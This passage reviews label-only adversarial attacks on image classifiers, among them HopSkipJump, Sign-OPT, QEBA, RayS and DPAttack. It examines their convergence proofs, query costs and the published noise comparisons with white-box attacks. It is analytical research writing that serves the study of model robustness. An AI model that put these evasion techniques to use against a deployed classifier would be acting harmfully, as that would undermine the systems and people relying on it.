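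Orthogonal directions noticeably improve the gradient estimate only when the number of queries per batch, B, is close to the input dimension, d. When B equals d, the cosine between the estimated and true gradients is 0.80 with orthogonal directions and 0.62 with independent ones. On ImageNet, with a few hundred queries per batch, the two methods give practically the same result.

All of these results assume that the boundary is nearly flat over the tiny distance δ. The gradient doesn't need to be large, because the labels depend only on its direction.

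### What the theorems prove

Chen and colleagues prove three theorems, and none of them covers the complete label-only attack.

The convergence theorem concerns an attacker who can compute the exact gradient of S. It assumes two labels and a margin S that is twice differentiable. The gradient of S must not change faster than in proportion to the distance moved (a Lipschitz condition, with constant L), and its length on the boundary must stay above some positive number. If the step in iteration t is the current distance times t^(−q), with q between ½ and 1, then

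1 − cos(angle between x_t − x and ∇S(x_t)) ≤ c · t^(q−1)

for some constant c. The angle therefore shrinks to zero, which means that the perturbation ends up at right angles to the boundary. Chen and colleagues call such a point stationary.

The nearest boundary point is stationary, but other points can be too. Suppose the original lies between two regions with wrong labels, one at a distance of 1 and the other at a distance of 3. The closest point of each region is stationary, and an attack that starts in the far region may converge to the farther point. The noise would then be three times the minimum, and the theorem would still hold.

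The theorem also requires q to be greater than ½, so it does not cover HopSkipJump's step size, which divides the distance by √t and corresponds to q = ½. The proof needs the squares of the relative step sizes to have a finite sum, and at q = ½ that sum is infinite. The final step of the proof is also questionable because it infers from a finite sum that the individual terms fall faster than 1/t, which is true if the terms decrease steadily but not in general. Without this inference, the argument supports only the weaker conclusion that the angle comes arbitrarily close to zero at some iterations.

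The theorem on the gradient estimate does apply to an attacker who sees only labels. For a point exactly on the boundary, and under the same Lipschitz condition, the cosine between the average estimate and the true gradient is at least

1 − 9L²δ²d² / (8‖∇S(x_t)‖²)

The average here is over infinitely many batches. As δ goes to zero, the bound goes to 1, so the estimate has no systematic error in direction. Choosing δ in proportion to 1/d keeps the bound from getting worse with larger images. A single batch can still be far off. On ImageNet, a batch of 100 labels gives a cosine of 0.02. The remaining theorem shows that subtracting the average label reduces this random scatter when the labels are sufficiently unbalanced.

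Ma and colleagues write that attacks of this type, including Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump, "lack convergence guarantees". The criticism is fair because the only convergence theorem requires the exact gradient, which a label-only attacker doesn't have.

HopSkipJump seems to work even on models that don't meet the smoothness conditions its theorems assume. Most image networks contain rectified linear units, whose output has a kink at zero, so the networks aren't twice differentiable everywhere. Chen and colleagues also ran the attack on a random forest that received MNIST digits reduced to pure black and white. It found adversarial examples even though that model has no useful gradient anywhere.

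### How many iterations a query budget allows

HopSkipJump uses 100·√t queries to estimate the gradient in iteration t, so each iteration takes more queries than the last. On ImageNet, each iteration also uses 26 queries for the binary search and at least one to test the step. The first five iterations take about 970 queries, and a sixth would exceed 1,000. By the same calculation, 5,000 queries allow 16 iterations and 20,000 allow 42. Chen and colleagues ran the attack for up to 25,000 queries, enough for only about 49 iterations.

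Li and colleagues observe that the gradient estimates use most of the queries. By this count, their share on ImageNet is about 86% after five iterations and 94% after 42, so a binary search that needed fewer queries would save little. The queries in each gradient estimate don't depend on each other, so the attacker can submit them together, whereas Boundary Attack has to wait for each answer before choosing the next step.

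HopSkipJump's gradient estimates remain poor throughout the attack. In iteration 42, the estimate uses about 650 labels and has a cosine of 0.05 with the true gradient. A perturbation in that direction alone would have to be 19 times the minimum size. HopSkipJump finds a smaller one because the components of successive steps along the true gradient add up, while the perpendicular components partly cancel.

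On a perfectly flat boundary, the gradient is the same everywhere, so one can estimate the effect of this accumulation by pooling all the labels into a single batch:

| Query budget (ImageNet) | Iterations | Labels used for gradients | Cosine if pooled | Noise as a multiple of the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 840 | 0.06 | 17 |
| 5,000 | 16 | 4,450 | 0.14 | 7.4 |
| 20,000 | 42 | 18,450 | 0.27 | 3.7 |

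Following the actual sequence of steps on a flat boundary gives nearly the same multiples. At 1,000 queries, the result is about 2.6 times the minimum on CIFAR-10 and 1.6 times on MNIST. The number of iterations is the same for all three datasets, so the difference comes from the accuracy of the gradients. Chen and colleagues found that the attack converged in fewer queries on MNIST, and they suspected that input size and boundary smoothness were responsible.

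These multiples are not reliable predictions for real networks. Between 1,000 and 20,000 queries, the calculated noise on ImageNet falls by a factor of 4.5, while the medians that Chen and colleagues measured fell by a factor of about 12. The calculation assumes a flat boundary, but real boundaries curve, probably most noticeably over the long distances that the attack covers early on. The flat case does show how slowly the attack can estimate an accurate direction from labels when an image has 150,528 values.

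### The starting point

To start an untargeted attack, Brendel and colleagues draw every pixel value at random and redraw the whole image if the model gives it the original label. For an ImageNet input, such an image is at least about 112 from the original in l2 distance, or 74 levels per value. Chen and colleagues instead blend noise into the original image and gradually increase the noise's share until the label changes. In their comparison, they started Boundary Attack the same way.

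A targeted attack can't rely on noise, because noise is unlikely to produce the one label that the attacker wants. For these attacks, Chen and colleagues drew a picture of the target class at random from the test set. (The section of their paper that summarises the algorithm has the two kinds of starting point the wrong way round, but the description of the experiments is clear.)

Both attacks make local changes to a starting image, so that image can determine where they end up. Brendel and colleagues ran the untargeted Boundary Attack on one image ten times from different starting noise, and the runs ended at two different perturbations of similar size. Chen and colleagues were more worried about targeted attacks, where they thought an arbitrary starting image might trap HopSkipJump in a bad local minimum.

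Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe (2021), in *RamBoAttack*, systematically searched CIFAR-10 for hard cases, meaning pairs of an original and a starting image for which an attack failed to get below an l2 distance of 0.9 within 50,000 queries. They found such pairs for Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT. In one case, where the goal was to have a car labeled as a dog, the methods that estimate gradients made no further progress even with 100,000 queries. Starting from a different dog picture gave HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT a better result for the same car but gave Boundary Attack a worse one. The outline of the starting image often stayed faintly visible in the final adversarial example.

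Vo and colleagues then took 100 hard cases for each attack and tried ten starting images per original. The size of the final perturbation depended heavily on the starting image. Because the attack had already failed on these cases, the results show how much a bad starting image can hurt, but not how much results typically vary.

Vo and colleagues suggest, as one explanation for the failure, that the gradient becomes small near a local minimum and the estimates become noisy. This can't be the reason when the boundary is nearly flat, because the labels don't depend on the size of the gradient. The bound on the estimate's systematic error indicates that a small gradient matters only if the boundary also curves noticeably within the distance δ. A local minimum is enough to explain the failure, since even an attack with exact gradients can stop there.

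The usual remedy for local minima is to restart the search from another starting point. This takes fairly little computation in a white-box attack, but a label-only attacker has to divide the query budget among the attempts. With 20,000 queries on ImageNet, HopSkipJump can run for 42 iterations from one starting image or for about five iterations from each of 20. Vo and colleagues know of no way to tell in advance which starting image will work best.

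## Later label-only attacks and what they do with fewer queries

HopSkipJump uses most of its queries to estimate gradients, and on large images the estimates stay poor. Later attacks save queries by using fewer to test each direction, making better use of the boundary's shape, searching fewer dimensions, or taking a direction from a substitute model. Many attacks combine two of these methods.

### Searching over directions

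The Opt attack introduced ray search, in which the attacker searches over directions instead of images. For a direction θ, let g(θ) be the distance from the original image to the first point along θ with a wrong label. The smallest value of g over all directions is the minimum perturbation size. To estimate how g changes, Opt compared g(θ) with g(θ + εu) for a random u and a small ε. Computing each value of g takes a binary search of tens of queries, so Opt often needed more than 20,000 queries for one image.

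Cheng, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *SIGN-OPT*, observed that one query is enough to learn whether g rises or falls. Their attack repeats four operations:

1. Measure g(θ) with a binary search.
2. Turn θ slightly towards a random u and submit the image at the old distance g(θ) in the new direction. If the label is wrong, the boundary is closer in that direction. If the label is correct, the boundary is farther away.
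3. Repeat this for many random directions, typically 200, and add them up, reversing those that brought the boundary closer.
4. Move θ against the sum, using a few more queries to choose the step length.

The second operation is the same test as a sideways step in Boundary Attack, but Sign-OPT uses both answers.

Cheng and colleagues reported that Sign-OPT needed 5 to 10 times fewer queries than the label-only attacks of the time. HopSkipJump, then a recent preprint, was slightly faster at first, but Sign-OPT caught up and ended with slightly less noise. Cheng and colleagues also proved a bound on the average length of the gradient of g, which is zero at a stationary point. The bound has a term of order d/√Q, where d is the number of input values and Q is the number of random directions per iteration. Running the attack longer doesn't reduce this term, and making it small would take on the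 order of d² directions per iteration, or about 23 billion for ImageNet.

Sign-OPT takes ordinary gradient steps. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) added momentum in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*. Their attack, ARS-OPT, tracks the current direction θ and a second vector m that accumulates earlier steps. Each iteration combines θ and m to get a point further ahead, estimates the gradient of g there with the one-query test, and updates both vectors. The update to m uses the estimate scaled up so that its average equals the true gradient. This scaling also magnifies the noise in the estimate, by a factor of about 2,100 with 200 random directions and an input of 299 by 299 pixels.

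For an idealised version of the attack, Xu and colleagues prove that the gap to the smallest g shrinks in proportion to 1/T² after T iterations, compared with (ln T)/T for Sign-OPT. The proof assumes that g is smooth and convex, but a smooth g can't be convex over all directions unless it is constant, because lengthening θ doesn't change g(θ). If g(a) < g(b) for two directions a and b, convexity requires g at the midpoint between a and any positive multiple of b to be at most the average of g(a) and g(b). But when the multiple is very large, the midpoint points almost exactly along b, so g there is close to g(b), which is above that average. The theorem can therefore describe the search near a solution at best, and the evidence for momentum has to come from experiments.

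### Using the shape of the boundary

HopSkipJump finds how far to step along its estimated gradient by trial and error. If the boundary is nearly flat, geometry can give the step size instead. GeoDA treats the boundary as flat around the current point. Tangent Attack chooses its next image by constructing a tangent, and SurFree tries directions in a geometric pattern without estimating a gradient.

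CGBA, the Curvature-aware Geometric Black-box Attack, is easy to follow. Duwe, Münz and Hoos, in *Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision-based Attacks*, describe it roughly as follows:

1. At the current boundary point, estimate the direction perpendicular to the boundary from the labels of nearby samples.
2. Draw a semicircle from the original image to the boundary point, bulging in the estimated direction.
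3. Run a binary search along the semicircle for the place where the label changes.

If the boundary is flat, the lines from its nearest point to the original image and to the current boundary point meet at a right angle. The nearest point therefore lies on the circle whose diameter runs from the original image to the current boundary point. In the two-value example from the previous section, the semicircle from (0, 0) to (3, 1) crosses the boundary at (0, 1), which gives the minimum perturbation, of length 1. HopSkipJump's first iteration reached a length of 1.23 from the same start.

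With a poor gradient estimate, the semicircle search finds only the closest boundary point in the plane that contains the estimate and the current perturbation. If the boundary is flat and both vectors have small cosines with the shortest path to it, the square of the new perturbation's cosine is about the sum of their squared cosines. Pooling all the labels into one batch gives nearly the same accuracy, so the semicircle avoids wasted steps but gets no more information from each label.

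### Searching fewer dimensions

QEBA, by Li and colleagues, keeps HopSkipJump's gradient estimate but draws the random directions from a smaller space, with m dimensions instead of d. One option is to draw a coarse random pattern and enlarge it to the image's size, so that neighbouring pixels change together. With the same small number of labels, the estimate is about √(d/m) times as accurate within the smaller space.

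Restricting the search to a smaller space would gain nothing if the space were chosen at random, because Fawzi and colleagues' result implies that the smallest perturbation within it would be larger by the same factor. QEBA can work only because image classifiers are unusually sensitive to smooth, low-frequency patterns, so a coarse grid contains more of the gradient than a random space of the same dimension would. The restriction may also leave more noise in the final image, because the best perturbation usually contains some fine detail.

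QE-DBA searches for perturbations using Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results of earlier queries and uses it to choose the next one.

### Directions from a substitute model

SQBA combines the gradient of a substitute model with HopSkipJump's estimate. PARS-OPT, the second attack by Xu and colleagues, adds substitutes to ARS-OPT:

1. Follow the current direction to the substitute's own decision boundary. This takes no queries to the target.
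2. Compute the gradient of the substitute's margin there.
3. Add this direction to the random ones and make them all perpendicular to each other.
4. On the target, test only the sign of the change in g along each random direction, but measure its size along the substitute's direction.

The last operation protects the attack against a bad substitute. If g hardly changes along the direction taken from the substitute, the attack gives that direction little weight, although measuring the change still uses queries.

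Even a rather inaccurate substitute can save many queries. Suppose its gradient has a cosine similarity of only 0.1 with the target's. By the formula in the previous section, an attacker would need about 4,300 labels at one boundary point to estimate an equally accurate direction for an image of 299 by 299 pixels. A substitute trained on similar data provides information that the attacker would otherwise have to get from the target one label at a time. Query counts don't include this information, so PARS-OPT and SQBA shouldn't count as evidence of what labels alone can achieve.

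Substitutes that resemble the target help more. Xu and colleagues attacked a transformer-based version of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. After 10,000 queries, the mean l2 distance was 24.02 without a substitute. Even ResNet-50, a convolutional network, more than halved it, to 11.55. ConViT, whose design is closer to the target's, reduced it to 10.61, and using both substitutes reduced it to 8.38.

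### The l2 attacks in one test

The same paper compares these ideas on Inception-v4, an undefended ImageNet classifier, using 1,000 images. The figures are mean l2 distances. At this image size, an l2 distance of 1 is a root-mean-square change of about 0.5 on the 0–255 pixel scale.

| Attack | Main idea | Untargeted, 2,000 queries | Untargeted, 10,000 queries | Targeted, 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
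| HopSkipJump | Gradient estimate | 44.53 | 11.65 | 19.52 |
| Sign-OPT | Ray search | 48.23 | 8.79 | 16.28 |
| ARS-OPT | Ray search with momentum | 46.60 | 9.30 | 12.69 |
| Tangent Attack | Geometry | 42.23 | 11.69 | 17.32 |
| SurFree | Geometry | 38.48 | 13.82 | 23.15 |
| GeoDA | Geometry | 20.12 | 9.69 | – |
| QEBA | Fewer dimensions | 16.54 | 3.66 | 9.25 |
| CGBA-H | Geometry, fewer dimensions | 15.12 | 4.10 | 11.56 |
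| ARS-OPT-S | Momentum, fewer dimensions | 25.02 | 3.92 | 7.38 |
| SQBA | One substitute | 19.03 | 7.42 | – |
| PARS-OPT | One substitute | 14.02 | 3.82 | 13.67 |
| PARS-OPT | Two substitutes | 9.91 | 3.05 | 12.32 |

Among label-only attacks, searching fewer dimensions made the largest difference. After 10,000 queries, QEBA's noise was less than a third of HopSkipJump's. ARS-OPT and ARS-OPT-S give a cleaner comparison, because they differ only in that ARS-OPT-S draws its random directions from a grid of 56 by 56 pixels. This reduces the search from 268,203 dimensions to 9,408 and the noise from 9.30 to 3.92, a factor of 2.4. If the smaller space had contained the whole gradient, each gradient estimate would have been about 5.3 times as accurate.

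Momentum helped less consistently. In untargeted attacks on Inception-v4, ARS-OPT was slightly worse than Sign-OPT at every budget from 4,000 to 10,000 queries. In targeted attacks it was better from 4,000 queries on, and its perturbation on CLIP after 10,000 queries was 24.02, compared with 35.71 for Sign-OPT. Tangent Attack ended with about the same perturbation as HopSkipJump in the untargeted test, as expected if geometry adds no information. GeoDA's perturbation was less than half of HopSkipJump's at 2,000 queries, but most of that advantage was gone by 10,000.

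The substitutes helped most early on. With 2,000 queries, PARS-OPT with two substitutes had the lowest noise in the table. With one substitute and 10,000 queries, it was slightly behind QEBA, a label-only attack from 2020. In targeted attacks with 20,000 queries, ARS-OPT-S did best without any substitute, and adding one raised its mean distance from 7.38 to 7.84. Xu and colleagues' claim to surpass 13 earlier attacks therefore depends on choosing a different variant for each task.

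### Comparing directions without measuring them

RayS uses l-infinity distance and considers only directions in which each entry is +1 or −1, the form that the best perturbation takes for a linear model. It starts with +1 everywhere and measures the distance to the boundary. Then it flips the signs in one half of the image, measures again and keeps the change if the boundary is closer. After trying both halves, it does the same with quarters, eighths and smaller blocks.

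Flipping blocks of signs works far better than guessing whole sign patterns. According to a bound in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), about 15 trillion random sign patterns would give an even chance of finding one with a cosine similarity of 0.1 to a CIFAR-10 gradient. The bound is loose, and a normal approximation suggests closer to 50 million, which is still far too many. The paper also proves that RayS approaches the sign pattern used by FGSM if it makes few mistakes in choosing blocks. FGSM is a weak white-box attack, so matching it would not bring RayS close to the minimum perturbation size.

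Each binary search in RayS takes about ten queries. Wang, Zuo and colleagues, in *ADBA*, which appeared at a 2025 conference, avoid most of this cost. To choose between two directions, the attacker only needs to know which one has the closer boundary, not how far away either boundary is. Their attack compares two flips at a time:

1. Submit both changed images at the current best noise limit. If neither has a wrong label, discard both directions.
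2. If both labels are wrong, lower the limit and test both again. If both labels are then correct, raise it.
3. Stop when exactly one of the two has a wrong label. Keep that direction, with the tested limit as its new noise limit.

Suppose the current limit is 0.2 and the two directions have boundaries at 0.13 and 0.07. Both succeed at 0.2, but only the second succeeds at 0.1, so four queries are enough to choose the second. These queries show only that its boundary is at most 0.1 away, so a later direction with a boundary at 0.08 could replace it despite being worse. Wang and colleagues accept such mistakes because ruling them out takes about twice as many queries and improves the result very little.

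A limit at the median of the likely boundary distances separates two independent directions half the time, so a comparison takes two rounds of two queries each on average. ADBA-md, the version that uses the median, needed 3.4 to 3.9 queries per comparison in practice, partly because some comparisons end after the first round.

The test used six ImageNet classifiers with 1,000 images each, a budget of 10,000 queries and an l-infinity limit of 0.05, or about 13 levels. ADBA-md succeeded on 99.5% to 100% of images and RayS on 98.8% to 100%, while HopSkipJump succeeded on 12.7% to 29.5%. On ResNet-50, ADBA-md averaged 686 queries per successful attack and RayS averaged 1,244.

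These attacks stop as soon as they are within the perturbation limit, which is large. Changing every value of a 224-by-224 image by 0.05 gives an l2 distance of about 19, twice the median that Chen and colleagues reported for HopSkipJump after 1,000 queries. At that size, a coarse pattern is often enough to change the label. On ResNet-50, the basic version of ADBA made about 169 comparisons per image, enough to set signs for blocks of roughly 590 values but not for individual values.

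DPAttack, by Liu and colleagues, improves the starting direction. It measures how strongly different spatial frequencies vary in the original image and draws a random pattern with the same balance of frequencies. It uses the signs of that pattern as its first direction, which takes no queries to compute. On ResNet-50, the average l-infinity distance to the boundary was 0.078 along this direction and 0.354 along ADBA's starting direction. The attack then flips patches of equal sign instead of fixed halves and quarters, so that it doesn't break up a useful pattern.

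Success rates on ResNet-50, with the same limit of 0.05 and 200 images, were:

| Attack | 50 queries | 100 queries | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 6.0% | 15.0% | 20.5% | 21.0% |
| RayS | 16.5% | 25.0% | 89.5% | 100% |
| ADBA | 22.5% | 49.5% | 93.5% | 100% |
| DPAttack | 55.0% | 66.0% | 97.5% | 100% |

DPAttack's better start matters most with very few queries, and by 5,000 queries all three discrete attacks succeed on every image. The DPAttack figures are for the version that selects its block size during the attack. This selection uses about 15 queries per image, so the success rate is zero with a limit of 10. Another version with a fixed block size reached 37% at that limit, but Liu and colleagues picked the size with the best average success rate across query limits, which somewhat favours that version.

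HopSkipJump's scores in both l-infinity tests look too low. Its noise should keep falling with more queries, yet its success rate in the table barely changes between 1,000 and 5,000. Wang and colleagues don't say whether they ran its l2 or its l-infinity version, and the l2 version would not minimize the l-infinity distance they tested. Even for the l2 version, though, their success rate of 12.7% on ResNet-50 is surprisingly low. Duwe and colleagues measured a median l2 distance of 2.49 for HopSkipJump on a ResNet-50 with the same budget, which is a root-mean-square change of 1.6 levels. A few pixels could still change by more than the limit of 13 levels, but probably not in seven images out of eight. The comparisons between RayS, ADBA and DPAttack are more reliable, because these attacks all search the same set of directions for the same goal.

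### Query budgets and tuning

Duwe and colleagues introduced DACES, an evolutionary attack, at a 2026 workshop. It searches for perturbations on a 16-by-16 pixel grid with three colour channels and scales them up to the size of the image. In each generation, the attack draws 23 candidate perturbations from a normal distribution. It ranks them from smallest to largest, placing those that fail to change the label last, then moves and reshapes the distribution towards the best ones. While the candidates are far from the decision boundary, it queries only the smallest few, which allows 80% more generations for the same number of queries.

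The median l2 distances for two of the seven ImageNet classifiers, over 200 images each, were:

| Attack | ResNet-50, 1,000 queries | ResNet-50, 10,000 | ResNet-50, 30,000 | VGG-16, 1,000 queries | VGG-16, 10,000 | VGG-16, 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 15.96 | 2.49 | 1.48 | 11.49 | 2.08 | 1.29 |
| DACES | 16.06 | 1.63 | 1.25 | 12.23 | 1.84 | 1.45 |
| Triangle Attack | 6.10 | 4.40 | 3.96 | 5.88 | 4.17 | 3.85 |
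| CGBA-H | 19.80 | 8.84 | 4.36 | 8.25 | 1.33 | 0.70 |

Triangle Attack is another geometric method. (Papers abbreviate both it and Tangent Attack as TA.) It estimates no gradients, so it can start reducing the noise immediately. At 1,000 queries it had the lowest noise on both networks, but it improved very little after that, and by 10,000 queries HopSkipJump had less noise. Attacks that first collect labels to estimate a gradient or fit a distribution reduce the noise more slowly at first but benefit more from additional queries.

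The target network matters as much as the query budget. After 30,000 queries, CGBA-H had the lowest noise on VGG-16 and the highest on ResNet-50. Duwe and colleagues suspect that the curvature of the networks' decision boundaries explains the difference, but their plots of the loss around individual images showed no clear pattern.

On small images, HopSkipJump still often outperforms later attacks. It did best on three of four CIFAR-100 classifiers, and on ResNet-50 its median perturbation after 10,000 queries was 0.11, compared with 0.45 for DACES. CIFAR-100 images have only 3,072 values, so HopSkipJump can estimate gradients fairly accurately without restricting its search to fewer dimensions. DACES also searched all the dimensions on these images.

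Tuning also affects these rankings. Duwe and colleagues used an automated search to choose settings for DACES that kept noise low across all budgets, but left the other attacks at their original settings. For CIFAR-100, they reused the ImageNet settings and changed only the step size. Some of DACES's advantage on ImageNet may come from tuning rather than from its evolutionary search. Tuning HopSkipJump for each network and budget might improve it as well.

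No single attack was best on every image. Taking the smallest perturbation that any of the five attacks found for each image gives an average l2 distance of 1.44 over the seven ImageNet classifiers, or 2.26 if DACES is left out. Running all five attacks takes 150,000 queries per image, so 1.44 is a tighter upper bound on the minimum perturbation, not the result of a 30,000-query attack.

Results for the same attack also differ between studies. Chen and colleagues reported a median distance of 0.84 for HopSkipJump after 20,000 queries on ImageNet, while Duwe and colleagues measured 1.48 after 30,000 queries on ResNet-50. That difference is larger than the gap between HopSkipJump and DACES on the same network, so a new attack's distance is informative only when compared with HopSkipJump's on the same model and images.

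## How much larger the noise is on an undefended classifier

Label-only attacks on undefended classifiers add nearly as little noise as white-box attacks when they can make hundreds of thousands of queries per image, and in some published tables they add less. With only a few thousand queries on a large photograph, they can add tens of times more noise than white-box attacks. The papers that introduced Boundary Attack, Opt, Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump all compare their attack with a white-box one, but the comparisons differ in networks, query budgets, averages and, most of all, how well the white-box attack performed.

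Dividing the label-only distance by the white-box distance gives a ratio that doesn't depend on the pixel scale. A ratio of 1 means equal noise. The published figures are medians or averages over many images, so the ratio can miss differences on individual images. For example, if the white-box distances for three images are 1, 2 and 6, and the label-only distances are 1.5, 2 and 12, the ratio of the medians is 1 and the ratio of the averages is about 1.7. The median ratio is 1 even though the label-only attack needed more noise on two of the three images.

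### Boundary Attack run to convergence

Brendel and colleagues compared Boundary Attack with FGSM, DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, they used the nine-layer networks from Carlini and Wagner's paper and 1,000 random validation images per dataset. For ImageNet, they used 250 images and three pretrained networks: VGG-19, ResNet-50 and Inception-v3. They searched for the smallest FGSM step that worked on each image and ran the original Carlini-Wagner code with its default settings.

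Their scores are median squared errors per value. Taking the square root and multiplying by √N gives median l2 distances, assuming the usual input sizes for the three ImageNet networks:

| Network | FGSM | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner | Boundary Attack | Boundary Attack ÷ best gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 5.74 | 1.84 | 1.31 | 1.68 | 1.28 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.277 | 0.133 | 0.152 | 0.131 | 0.98 |
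| VGG-19 | 0.388 | 0.169 | 0.293 | 0.209 | 1.24 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.388 | 0.106 | 0.182 | 0.123 | 1.15 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.510 | 0.118 | 0.143 | 0.132 | 1.12 |

Boundary Attack added 12% to 28% more noise than the best gradient attack on four of the networks. On CIFAR-10 it added 2% less, which is too small a difference to mean much. The 24% gap on VGG-19 is 53% when measured in the original squared errors.

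The "best gradient attack" is DeepFool everywhere except on MNIST, which is suspicious because a well-implemented Carlini-Wagner attack came much closer to the minimum than DeepFool did in AttackBench, the benchmark of gradient attacks described earlier. In this comparison, Carlini-Wagner returned 73% more noise than DeepFool on VGG-19, and more noise than Boundary Attack on all four colour-image networks. Comparing only Carlini-Wagner and Boundary Attack on those networks would therefore suggest that labels are more useful than gradients.

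A white-box attacker can always ignore the gradients and run Boundary Attack, so the smallest perturbation available to that attacker can't be larger than the one Boundary Attack finds. If the ratio of Boundary Attack's perturbation size to the white-box attack's is below 1 on the same model and images, the white-box attack did not find the smallest perturbation. The same may be true when the ratio is slightly above 1.

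The targeted comparison used only Carlini-Wagner as a white-box baseline. Boundary Attack's distance was 1.16 times Carlini-Wagner's on MNIST, 1.05 times on CIFAR-10 and 1.32 times on VGG-19.

The remaining differences matter little in practice for ImageNet. Boundary Attack's distance of 0.123 on ResNet-50 is a root-mean-square change of about 0.08 levels out of 255. If the noise is spread fairly evenly, saving the picture as an ordinary 8-bit file would round away most of it, and most of DeepFool's 0.106 as well. Boundary Attack also needed the 1.2 million model calls per image mentioned earlier to get its noise this low.

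### A stronger white-box baseline in the Opt paper

Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, introduced Opt and compared it with both Boundary Attack and Carlini-Wagner. They used the same network designs for MNIST and CIFAR-10, a ResNet-50 for ImageNet and 100 random validation images per dataset. For Carlini-Wagner, they searched for the best penalty weight c on each image. Their figures are average l2 distances, with the average number of queries in brackets:

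| Dataset | Carlini-Wagner | Boundary Attack | Ratio | Opt | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.99 | 1.11 (143,357) | 1.12 | 1.01 (126,486) | 1.02 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.101 | 0.150 (220,144) | 1.48 | 0.145 (133,662) | 1.43 |
| ImageNet | 1.94 | 3.77 (260,797) | 1.95 | 3.11 (237,342) | 1.61 |

The table shows the largest query budget for each attack. With roughly half that many queries on ImageNet, Boundary Attack's average perturbation was 5.98, or 3.1 times Carlini-Wagner's, and Opt's was 4.71, or 2.4 times Carlini-Wagner's. After 71,100 queries, Opt's was still 3.6 times as large.

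The targeted results, which cover only MNIST and CIFAR-10, were closer to Carlini-Wagner's. Boundary Attack's distance was 1.32 times Carlini-Wagner's on MNIST and 1.12 times on CIFAR-10, and Opt's was 1.21 times on both.

Some classifiers have no gradient-based attack to compare with. Cheng and colleagues also ran Opt on gradient-boosted decision trees, whose output changes in jumps and has no useful gradient. On an MNIST tree model with 98.1% accuracy, the average distance after about 32,000 queries was 0.55, roughly half of what Opt needed on the neural network, which had 99.5% accuracy.

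### Why the two papers disagree

Brendel and colleagues found that Boundary Attack's perturbations were the same size as those of the best gradient attack on CIFAR-10 and 15% larger on an ImageNet ResNet-50. The Opt paper reports that they were 48% larger on CIFAR-10 and 95% larger on ImageNet. The reasons for this discrepancy seem to differ between the two datasets.

On CIFAR-10, most of the disagreement between the two papers comes from the white-box attack. Boundary Attack's distance was similar in both, at 0.131 in Brendel and colleagues' paper and 0.150 in the Opt paper, and part of that gap may only be because one is a median and the other an average. Carlini-Wagner's distance was a third lower in the Opt paper, at 0.101 compared with 0.152. In the Opt paper's test, raising Boundary Attack's queries from about 124,000 to 220,000 reduced its noise by only 5%, so more queries would hardly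 have helped. If 0.101 is a fair white-box figure for this network, Brendel and colleagues' 0.131 is about 1.3 times as large, similar to their ratio for MNIST.

The earlier paper's Carlini-Wagner baseline found perturbations far larger than the minimum. Cheng and colleagues blame this on using a single value of c without searching for the best one. Brendel and colleagues say only that they left all settings at their defaults. They counted 16,000 forward passes for Carlini-Wagner, more than one run of the usual 10,000 steps would take, so the attack probably tried several values of c.

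On ImageNet, the query budget alone could explain the disagreement. Boundary Attack's average noise was still falling quickly when the Opt experiments stopped, and roughly doubling the queries had just cut it by 37%. At that rate, it would have matched Carlini-Wagner's 1.94 after about 770,000 queries, well below the 1.2 million that Brendel and colleagues used. This is a rough estimate, because the rate must slow as the attack approaches the minimum. Cheng and colleagues say that limiting the queries made the label-only attacks look much worse on ImageNet.

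The Opt paper's use of averages probably also widened the gap, because an attack that stops early leaves a lot of noise on some images, which raises its average. A white-box attack that has finished on every image leaves fewer images with that much noise.

The two papers also used different networks and images, even where the network designs were the same. On MNIST, both attacks returned less noise in the Opt paper than in the earlier one, with Boundary Attack's figure falling from 1.68 to 1.11 and Carlini-Wagner's from 1.31 to 0.99. Neither a better white-box baseline nor a smaller query budget would lower both figures. With only 100 images per dataset, the choice of images alone could shift an average noticeably.

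### When the label-only attack appears to win

The Sign-OPT paper, which shares several authors with the Opt paper, has yet another set of white-box figures. Cheng and colleagues again used 100 images per dataset, the same network designs and a ResNet-50 of the same accuracy:

| Dataset | Carlini-Wagner | Sign-OPT (queries) | Ratio | Boundary Attack (queries) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.88 | 1.09 (14,000) | 1.24 | 2.13 (14,000) | 2.4 |
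| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.13 (12,000) | 0.52 | 0.78 (12,000) | 3.1 |
| ImageNet | 1.51 | 2.99 (30,000) | 2.0 | 17.40 (30,000) | 11.5 |
| ImageNet | 1.51 | 1.21 (160,000) | 0.80 | 4.62 (160,000) | 3.1 |

The original caption labels these figures as averages, but they are probably medians. According to the accompanying text, Sign-OPT reached a median below 3.0 on ImageNet in fewer than 30,000 queries, which matches the 2.99 in the table. The success rates are also consistent with medians, since exactly 50% of the images were within a distance of 3.0 at that point.

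Cheng and colleagues conclude that Sign-OPT's results are comparable with Carlini-Wagner's, and better on CIFAR-10. Sign-OPT also had higher success rates on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded within a distance of 0.5 on 95% of images, compared with 85% for Carlini-Wagner. On ImageNet, the rates within a distance of 3.0 were 90% for Sign-OPT and 80% for Carlini-Wagner.

Sign-OPT's result on CIFAR-10 is impressive for an attack that used only 12,000 queries, but its ratio of 0.52 is due more to the baseline than to the attack. The Opt paper reports an average of 0.101 for Carlini-Wagner on the same network design at the same accuracy, which would raise Sign-OPT's ratio to about 1.3.

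The papers' CIFAR-10 results agree much better for label-only attacks than for white-box ones. Given enough queries, Boundary Attack, Opt and Sign-OPT all reach a perturbation size between 0.13 and 0.15 on this network design, while the figures for the white-box Carlini-Wagner attack are 0.101, 0.152 and 0.25. Much of the apparent disagreement about label-only attacks therefore comes from differences in how well the Carlini-Wagner attack performed.

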